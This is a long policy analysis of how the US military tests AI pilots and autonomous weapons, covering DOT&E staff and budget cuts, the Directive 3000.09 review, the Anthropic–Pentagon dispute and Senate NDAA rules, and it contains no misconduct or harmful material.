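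The flights showed that a team can test a learning AI pilot safely, but they provide much less evidence of how reliable one is. If 21 flights had tested a single version without a failure, they would support a failure rate below about 13 in 100. However, the software kept changing, sometimes within a day. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told reporters in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

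His team did find a practical way to handle updates. It could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and switch between versions of the same AI in the air between fights. Defense One quotes Valpiani calling this a "paradigm change". An operator who can return to an older, better-tested version has some protection against an update that goes wrong.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

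The pilots' reaction is also an example of opacity, since they could see what the AI did but not why. Wallin recommends that developers consider explainability early, so that operators can follow the system's reasons, though he accepts that this may reduce performance. A tactic nobody has seen before may win more fights, but if testers and operators will not accept it, the system may not be used.

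According to the guidebook, technical methods of explanation can sometimes show when and why a system fails, and can help locate the conditions in which a small change in input produces a sharp change in output. Researchers can also measure the operators. In the Air Combat Evolution program, pilots flew in jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. Researchers want trust to match how good the system is, since the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much.

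Testers can choose the right methods only if they know a system contains AI. Wallin warns of "hidden AI". For example, a company might sell a sensor without telling the buyer that it uses a neural network to recognize targets, and testers would then treat it as ordinary software. He wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns.

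Engineers can also limit the damage from decisions they cannot explain by using runtime assurance, in which a monitor continuously checks whether the learned system is reliable enough to use. It may check whether the input resembles anything in the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the output. If a check fails, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup that performs worse on average but is more dependable. An autopilot might use a neural network for most of a flight and switch to a conventional program near the ground.

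According to the Department of Defense, testers must then also check that the monitor detects in real time when the network becomes unreliable, that the switch to the backup is quick and smooth, that the backup can do the job, and that the parts do not interact badly. If the backup is a person, they also have to test for fatigue, inattention and slow reactions. The boredom that dulled the Patriot crews would be a danger here too.

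### Test ranges for aircraft without crews

Wallin's last recommendation concerns the safety rules for tests, which the military wrote mainly for vehicles with people in them. A crash during a test of a crewed fighter may kill the pilot, while a drone crash on an empty range loses the program money and time. He wants the rules to reflect this difference so that tests become more efficient. If tests were cheaper and allowed more risk, testers could run more trials and push a system until it fails, which is how they learn its limits.

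The change also has a limit, because an armed drone that loses its way can still hurt people on the ground or in other aircraft. The AI pilots of the X-62A flew with people on board because nobody was yet sure the AI was reliable.

One compromise mixes real and simulated elements. Aerospace America describes later tests with the X-62A in which AI pilots flew the real jet and tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took over once the jet had dodged the missile, been hit by it or passed a safety limit. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends this kind of mixture, which it calls "live, virtual, and constructive testing". The X-62A tests involved real aerodynamics, but their results still depend on how well the software imitates the missile.

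Live tests remain small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that, in another program, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed jet 27 times in eight flights. Even if the intercepts were independent, 27 successes would not quite be enough to support a failure rate under 1 in 10.

### Systems that pass alone and fail together

In CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), Wallin argues that groups of autonomous systems create risks that do not appear when testers examine one system at a time. He imagines a war in eastern Europe in 2035. A surveillance drone reports what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before crashing into a target. The munitions come from different manufacturers. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel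 carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming has cut the munitions off from their operators, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

Suppose the requirement is to misidentify no more than 1 vehicle in 100, each munition just meets it, and their errors are independent. The two munitions will then disagree about roughly 2 vehicles in every 100. If the pair strikes whenever either munition reports an enemy, it will attack about 2 of every 100 friendly vehicles it examines, and so fail the requirement that each munition met. If both must agree, the figure falls to 1 in 10,000, but about 2 of every 100 enemy tanks escape. The result depends on the rule for combining their reports, which testers don't test when they examine each munition separately.

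Movement causes similar trouble. Two makers might each program their drones to climb when another aircraft comes close. Each drone passes every test against an aircraft that holds its course, but when the two drones meet, both climb and they collide.

Crews avoid such accidents because they share training and habits. Two ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard without needing to discuss it. Wallin recommends "behavioral standards" of this kind for machines, for instance on how they keep out of each other's way and line of fire. Existing technical standards mainly govern how machines exchange messages, which is not enough, because the munitions in his story could have exchanged data on what they detected and still had no rule for what to do. He also wants the military services to give someone responsibility for making their systems work together, and the testing authorities to certify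 that they do.

Certification takes many trials because ten types of autonomous system form 45 pairs, and each pair has to be tested. At 299 trials per pair, testers would need 13,455 trials to support a rate under 1 in 100 for every pair, and an update to one type would call for new trials with the other nine. Wallin hopes shared simulation tools will help, because companies that develop against the same models tend to build compatible systems. At the CNAS event, he accepted that systems will always behave unexpectedly in some unusual cases. Buying everything from one company would reduce the disagreements, but the systems would then share the same flaws. Scharre had the same worry about identical weapons.

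### Where the experts agree

Wallin's conclusions resemble those of groups with different backgrounds. The National Academies' committee came from universities, research centers and industry, while the Pentagon's guidebook describes its contents as the test community's current consensus. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts settled on after nearly two years of talks. The talks were unofficial and included academics and former officials, so the practices do not bind any government.

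| | Main concern | Distinctive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Wallin (CNAS) | Catching problems early and getting operators to accept the system | Find AI by its troublesome characteristics and require companies to disclose it |
| National Academies | The Air Force's ability to test AI at all | A senior official as "AI test and evaluation champion" |
| Pentagon guidebook | Errors that follow no predictable pattern | Measure average and worst-case performance separately |
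| 22 practices | Safety across countries | Investigate serious incidents, and publish parts of the testing process |

All four treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life. They agree that testers should join while engineers are still designing the system, and that a component's performance does not determine the whole system's. The 22 practices require test conditions as close as possible to those of real use, and a plan for validating any simulation. Testers should also look for possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems. Chinese and American experts could agree on these practices because they are sound engineering and reveal no secrets, but it is harder to know whether either military follows them.

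In 2023 the National Academies wrote that the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI and would remain unable to without much better testing. They asked for far more money for testing than it had received. Their *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) adds that the champion for testing should be a general or senior civilian with the authority and resources to make testing part of development.

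None of the four documents specifies how many mistakes are acceptable or how many trials are enough. The National Academies come closest when they ask what level of testing is "necessary and sufficient" over a system's life, but they don't answer the question. A weapon that defends a ship from missiles should not have the same limit on errors as a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, so the guidebook is right to leave acceptable error to people who know the mission.

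But even if a document cannot set the number, it can require each program to set one. Before testing began, the program office would write down the highest failure rate it would accept, how confident it wanted to be that the true rate was no higher, and the conditions in which this should hold. Reviewers could then check whether the tests supported that claim. Without such a record, a program could call 40 successful trials sufficient, and reviewers would have no agreed standard for objecting.

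Wallin worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by "lumping everything together" under a single strict standard. He told the audience at the CNAS event that an AI system that handles personnel paperwork should not face the same tests as a weapon. He proposes listing the characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain, instead of arguing over definitions of AI. Systems with those characteristics would get extra money and scrutiny early on, and familiar kinds of automation would not be included by accident.

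The 22 practices are more cautious. Under them, governments should follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, which means favoring pause and review when the effects of a new technology are unknown or in dispute. The principle fits a system whose mistakes can kill someone before anyone can correct them better than it fits a personnel system, whose mistakes people can usually find and correct. Wallin's list of characteristics would be more useful if it included whether a mistake can be corrected before it kills someone.

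## Does the Pentagon have the testers that its policy assumes?

Wallin's proposals and the directive both assume that the Pentagon has people who know how to test a weapon that learns and who can report a failure without answering to the program that built it. Since May 2025, the office that checks the rest of the Pentagon's tests has had far fewer such people.

### Who tests, and who checks the testers

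Most testing happens inside the organizations that want the weapon. The contractor and the program office, the team that manages the purchase, run developmental tests. The services' own test organizations, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, run operational tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also describes live-fire tests in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which measure whether a weapon destroys its targets and whether a vehicle or aircraft survives enemy fire. The service test organizations are separate from the program offices, but both answer to the leaders of the same service.

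Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, in 1983 as a check from outside the services. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an Army antiaircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. The Senate voted for the office 91–5, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. DOT&E's director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The services do most of the testing. DOT&E approves the operational test plan of every major weapons program, monitors the tests, and reports to Congress each year on the results.

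The directive on autonomous weapons requires the office to oversee the development of realistic operational testing standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to evaluate whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. If a weapon is not on the office's oversight list, the service that wants it also judges its tests.

The senior review does not fill this gap. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing, votes only before formal development, when there are test plans to judge but few results. None of the three officials who vote before fielding is responsible for testing, so they need someone else to tell them whether the tests were adequate.

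### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports.

Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total staff of 94, including 82 civilians. A second GAO report with the same main title, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), gives a breakdown by unit.

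| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because it omits a unit that the office abolished. The office closed two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That was probably the old unit whose work was closest to AI. The cyber and space units recovered most of their posts, but the land unit had only 5 of its 19.

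The most recent public count, from January 2026, is 45 authorized civilian posts. That is 50 percent more than Hegseth's order allowed, but only 36 percent of the previous 126. Fewer people may be at work, because some authorized posts are usually empty.

The office's list of programs also shrank, to 173 in fiscal year 2025 from between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office has nearly four programs for each civilian post, up from about two.

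### The money

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, based on figures in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| Millions of dollars | 2025 spending | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
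| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for live-fire work by about 90 percent, eliminate the line for analysis, and leave fewer people to check the testing. But it would raise a central fund for test ranges and equipment from $807.5 million to $1,153.8 million.

It is also requesting $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Nearly all of that is mandatory money, which Congress would have to approve separately from the normal yearly budget. Even the $1 billion in the normal budget request is about nine times what the test office would get. The comparison is rough, because programs pay for much of their own testing, but it shows how quickly the work of checking autonomous systems could outgrow the staff.

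Congress has resisted the cuts so far. In June 2025 House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain them, citing an "increasing need for independent operational test and evaluation" (Bertuca 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). Congress then gave the office almost as much for 2026 as the office had spent in 2025. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act also requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to do the job. The law sets no amount, so the Pentagon can argue that a smaller office needs only $112.4 million.

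Lawmakers also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing. By May 2026 it had missed that deadline. In its statement on fiscal 2027 spending, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticized the Pentagon for funding multiyear munitions purchases with one-time mandatory money. The Pentagon also wants to use that kind of money for the autonomous warfare group.

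### The case for a smaller office

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. The services already have trained testers, and a second group of officials examining the same plans may add months and find little. Hegseth made the wider case in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A test that delays a weapon by a year also endangers the soldiers who go without it, and that danger will not appear in the test report.

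In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in its 2019 survey. Programs often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO disagrees because, in its experience, programs start with unrealistic plans and testing exposes them. If GAO is right, skipping a test would hide the problem without fixing it.

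The expected savings are also doubtful. They equal 86 percent of the office's 2025 spending, and even the 2027 request would save only about $224 million compared with 2026.

Losing the office's non-statutory functions would matter most for autonomous weapons. The law requires the office to oversee major programs, which are mostly expensive, but does not explicitly cover the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast route for prototypes and for weapons that the services want within a few years. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programs. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. If the office kept only its statutory functions, it would drop these programs first, and a cheap armed drone is more likely to come through the middle tier than through the slower route. The directive's testing rules apply to every route, but for most middle-tier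 programs nobody outside the service checks that testers follow them.

### The case against

Critics worry mainly about independence. Former senior defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, that the order could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. The office's deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal to two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Lower-ranking staff now do that work on top of their own programs, and they will find it harder to tell a general that his missile failed. The director is trying to upgrade the posts.

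The office has lost expertise as well. Its staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and reported gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter for autonomous weapons because jamming can cut a weapon off from its operator. The office had relied on outside contractors for missing expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. When Hegseth stopped the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stores the office's test data, the staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

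Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, called the order a "costly and reckless decision". In their August 2026 letter, they complained that the Pentagon had still given no analysis to justify it. They also asked why the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website. POGO has since put copies in its own archive.

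Some critics suspect that the order was partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, attributes this claim to unnamed sources, and nobody has confirmed it publicly.

GAO's findings are the strongest part of the case against, but much of the evidence about effects comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who saw their colleagues lose their jobs and have reason to think the office needs more people. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

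The Patriot's history supports both sides. Operational testers found the flaw behind the Tornado shootdown before the war, so realistic tests can find deadly faults. But the Army did not act on the finding, even though the operational test office was 20 years old by then. Independent testing therefore helps only if someone with authority over the program acts on the results.

### How the office now treats AI

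In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade supports Hegseth's changes to weapons buying. In the introduction, he lists AI and autonomy with hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum technology as fields that testers must keep up with. His main proposal is to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Evaluators would use data from all three stages and from early use by troops.

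Wallin and GAO also want testers involved earlier, and pooling data across test stages would help reach the many trials needed to detect rare failures. Suppose a contractor runs 200 trials without a failure and operational testers run another 100, also without a failure. The combined 300 trials exceed the 299 needed to support a failure rate under 1 in 100. But if the contractor tested an older version of the software, on a clear range with no jamming, the 100 operational trials are the only good evidence about the weapon that troops will get, and they support only a rate under about 3 in 100. Someone independent has to decide which trials count, and merging the stages makes that judgment more important.

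DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter is more specific. Measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires people who know software integration and data analysis. For autonomous systems, the office wants a credible simulated test range that can run the weapon's real software and hardware. It also plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce, including in emerging technology.

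### Whether policy follows good practice

The 2025 GAO review began before the cuts and asked a different question, whether the Pentagon's testing policies match what successful companies do. GAO looked for four practices:

- Testers help to plan the program from the start.
- Tests come in repeated cycles as the design changes.
- Testers use *digital twins*, virtual copies of a system, and *digital threads*, which connect its data from design to use.
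- Users give feedback throughout.

Policies for buying software and for urgent needs contained some of this, but policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The services' own policies added little, and GAO found the same gaps in the planning documents of weapons programs it examined. AI software bought on its own may therefore come under better rules than the same software inside a missile.

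GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly that the Pentagon and the services write these practices into binding policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to Senator Warren's office. GAO assessed binding policies rather than optional guidance, so some test teams may already work better than their rules require. But optional guidance is easier to ignore than binding policy when a program is late.

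Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul came too late for GAO to assess. It directs the Pentagon to modernize test facilities, as GAO would like, and to reduce oversight of testing.

### The pressure from China

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wants testers in combat units, has warned that competition with China puts pressure on testing. If a rival might field a drone swarm next year, everyone can see the delay a six-month test would cause, but the harm from skipping it stays hidden until the weapon fails. Hegseth has turned that pressure into policy by making speed the "organizing principle" of weapons buying.

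CNAS's proposals need more testers than the Pentagon had even before the order. In *Safe and Effective*, published two months earlier, Wallin asked for extra money and early scrutiny for systems that are hard to test. Scharre argued in 2026 that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster while its methods for establishing trust catch up. That also requires people to develop those methods, so faster adoption alone would not follow his advice.

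### What would show that weapons get less testing?

No public evidence yet shows that the Pentagon has fielded a badly tested weapon because of the cuts. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case. The staff figures and the shorter list show that fewer people check the tests, but the services may still run as many trials as before.

An auditor could find out by comparing weapons fielded before and after May 2025. For each weapon, the auditor would need to know whether it finished operational testing before troops received it, how many trials used the final software, whether the trials included jamming and other enemy action, and whether anyone outside the service reviewed the results.

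The comparison has to separate the buying routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of ordinary programs finish operational testing before fielding but only 40 percent of fast ones do. If the fast route grows from 20 to 60 percent of all programs, the overall share finishing testing falls from 80 to 60 percent, although neither route has changed. Troops would be getting less-tested weapons because more programs used the fast route, not because the office shrank. If the share also fell within each route, the loss of oversight would be a more likely cause.

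A weapon that took 12 years to develop and reached troops in 2026 probably went through most of its tests before the order. Any effect of the order should appear first in drones and software on the fast route, which are the programs the office is least likely to oversee.

The office's old reports and oversight lists contain much of the baseline. If the office stops publishing them, outsiders will have the before half of the comparison, and only Congress will be able to ask for the rest. The other evidence would be faults that troops find in the field and that a realistic test should have caught.

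## Should the rules on autonomous weapons be loosened, tightened or made law?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that. Previously it had to renew the policy only once a decade. By early December 2026, the latest public version was still the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it.

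The memorandum says little about what will change. It directs the defense secretary to take account of fast-moving AI, respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that competitors disregard such oversight. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

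But the same policy requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines these terms strictly. *Robustness* includes keeping up performance outside the intended operating conditions. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a munition that flies out of radio contact and picks its own target is not controllable in this sense. Drafters could cite the memorandum either to write a stricter directive than the current one, by applying these definitions literally to weapons, or to abolish the senior review, by treating it as an unnecessary barrier.

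Scharre does not appear to have commented publicly on the order, which came three months after his March essay on AI warfare. Horowitz, his former co-author at CNAS, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his Pentagon office had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technologies. He was not very worried about an update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

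### What Anthropic and the Pentagon meant by "fully autonomous"

Four months before the memorandum, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when the talks failed in late February, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was still using Claude when the war with Iran began, as the talks collapsed. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

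The two sides defined the disputed term differently. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes Anthropic's red line as covering weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The directive's category is much wider because it also covers weapons that someone is watching and can stop. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore autonomous under the directive but does not cross Anthropic's line. It is unclear whether a munition that searches for any tank of one model crosses that line, because a person launched it but nobody chose the specific tank.

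Pentagon officials have added a third usage. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not contain that phrase. If it means that a person approves every target, then all the Pentagon's weapons are semi-autonomous and none needs the senior review. It rules out no weapon, including those Anthropic refused to support, if it means only that a responsible person is somewhere in the chain of command. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore have signed a contract promising human involvement and then disagreed about whether it allowed a tank-hunting munition.

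Just Security argues that agreements between militaries and companies are more likely to last if both use the same public vocabulary. A shared vocabulary would help but would not settle who decides. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The memorandum made this view policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

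The administration has a good argument here. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails. If companies cannot set limits, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules remain, so it matters more what those rules contain and who can change them.

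Human Rights Watch thinks the Pentagon had already begun to loosen the rules. It wrote that Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The word "apparently" matters because the directive containing the requirement remained in force, and omitting a rule from a memo does not necessarily cancel it. But operators who read only the newer memo might reasonably conclude that the rule mattered less.

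### The Senate's text

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate's response to the same dispute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also drew heavily on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot.

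The committee's text starts from the directive and goes further in several places.

| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a weapon | It keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators can supervise it, intervene and terminate |
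| Senior review | Policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite | Law, which only Congress can rewrite |
| Operational test office | Evaluates weapons under its oversight | Ensures that covered systems work against enemies who adapt |
| After fielding | Monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use | Also a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |

The text would also require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also wanted to ban its use for choosing nuclear targets, but the text would not.

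The rule on stopping a weapon could be the strictest or the weakest, depending on what counts as supervision. If supervision requires a live link to the weapon, the law would forbid a munition that searches for tanks where the enemy is jamming radios. The directive allows such a munition with senior approval. If supervision only requires a person to set limits before launch, the law would add little. The committee probably did not intend a ban, because in the same text it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

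The rule on records would also be hard to follow. A trained network has no written logic to store, so engineers would have to decide what counts as a record of how it reached a decision. A loitering munition would have to transmit its records before impact, over links that the enemy may be jamming.

The repository is less glamorous but may be more useful. Based on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 alone, the upper end of the range for the expected number of shootdowns in a similar war is about 30 times the lower end. If crews had also recorded, say, 20 near misses, the expected number of near misses would lie between about 12 and 31, a range whose upper end is only about two and a half times the lower. Analysts would still need to know how many friendly aircraft the batteries had watched, and soldiers would have to report mistakes that hurt nobody. The Army would also have to act on the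 reports, which it failed to do after 1991.

The plan also gives more work to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Unless Congress pays for the staff, the office could not do the work the law would require.

### A stalled bill and a planned command

The bill stalled for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the committee approved its draft 18–9 on June 10. On July 14 the Senate voted 50–46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its own version 216–212 on July 22. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats opposed both versions because of the war in Iran. The House also attached a bill on voter identification, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that one.

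Senate leaders moved to take up the bill again on July 27, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee still cited it by its bill number in November, and Congress was working on it in early December. Since the 1970s, defense authorization bills have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year starts, so this one was already later than usual.

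Even if the bill passes, the committee's rules may not survive negotiations between the two chambers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version requires updates to the policy on autonomous weapons, a weaker demand than writing the policy into law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

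Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. The Senate committee's bill contains a similar proposal. The project's leaders set out their timetable in a November 30 memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They intend to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but if it doesn't, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

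The command's timetable includes new career fields for robotics, which could help with an old complaint of Hawley's, that the Army moves soldiers out of technical jobs before they master them. The command could also pool test results that are now held in separate programs. But it is supposed to have powers like those of a military service, including over buying, so it would want the weapons quickly and also have a say in whether they are ready. The milestones Vincent lists cover the commander, the careers and the buying powers, but not testing. If the command does its own operational tests, an outside check on them would be even more important.

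### Treating the software chain as a weapon

Some analysts think the directive regulates the wrong thing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right, and that the Pentagon should rewrite its definition to include it. These tasks are part of what the military calls the *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

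Early in the war in Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that its records had labeled as a military facility. According to NOTUS, outdated data was reportedly the cause. If so, testing the missile would not have exposed the problem, since a missile that hits the building an operator selected has worked correctly. Nobody has shown that AI was to blame, but the directive mostly does not cover the data and software behind such a choice, because they do not fire anything.

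Errors can also build up along a chain of programs. Suppose four programs in turn identify an object, combine reports about it, rank it as a target and match it to a weapon, and each makes 1 mistake in 100. If the mistakes are independent and no program catches another's, the chain gets almost 4 targets in 100 wrong, even though each program meets a limit of 1 in 100. Testers would have to examine the whole chain to find that out.

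The drawback of the CSIS proposal is its breadth. A headquarters uses many programs that affect what it attacks, including maps and intelligence databases, and engineers update them constantly. If each counted as part of a weapon, the rule that a substantial change requires a new review could have senior officials reviewing software updates all year. Wallin's warning against "lumping everything together" applies here too. A narrower rule could cover a chain only when its output leads to an attack without a person checking the target against independent information.

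Just Security prefers a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and decide how to classify AI agents that plan operations. It also points out that some weapons can already act alone and count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military has chosen to use them. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing contact, but a human pilot still flew them until the final dive. Because the classification depends on how a weapon is used, a commander's order can change it without anyone modifying or testing the weapon.

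### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva in March 2026 to push back against the American shift. Events in Washington strengthen the campaign for a treaty because they show that one administration can rewrite another's rules and that a company can lose its contracts for setting its own limits. A treaty would survive a change of government better than government rules or company limits, although states can withdraw from it.

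In 2023 the UN called for a binding instrument by 2026, but governments have not agreed on one. Just Security attributes the slow progress mainly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. Two cases show why the definition matters. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian munition, the V2U, as autonomous and able to find and attack targets without radio contact. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to conclude that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya by itself. Its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

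Campaigners say these weapons show that time is running out, while opponents say they suggest that a treaty would bind the countries that obey it while Russia carried on. Enforcement may be the harder problem, because inspectors who took apart a Kargu-2 would learn what it can do but not whether someone approved a particular strike. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty against weapons that target people, which would be somewhat easier to check because a sensor or training set built to recognize people leaves physical evidence. However, a weapon may have software that recognizes people so that it can avoid hitting them.

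Scharre stands between these camps because he wanted a high bar of military necessity but no ban. Horowitz, though calm about the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. That phrase leaves open whether the human decides on each target or only on the launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favors a minimum standard in law.

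### Rules that change every year

The case for a yearly review is that the technology changes faster than the policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI will be out of date within six months. But developers need stable rules. A major program that takes 12 years to deliver its first weapons could go through a dozen annual reviews, and it might win approval for development under one standard and then need approval for fielding under a very different one.

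Officials must follow a directive, but the secretary can change it and outsiders cannot enforce it. The memorandum that ordered the update states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government.

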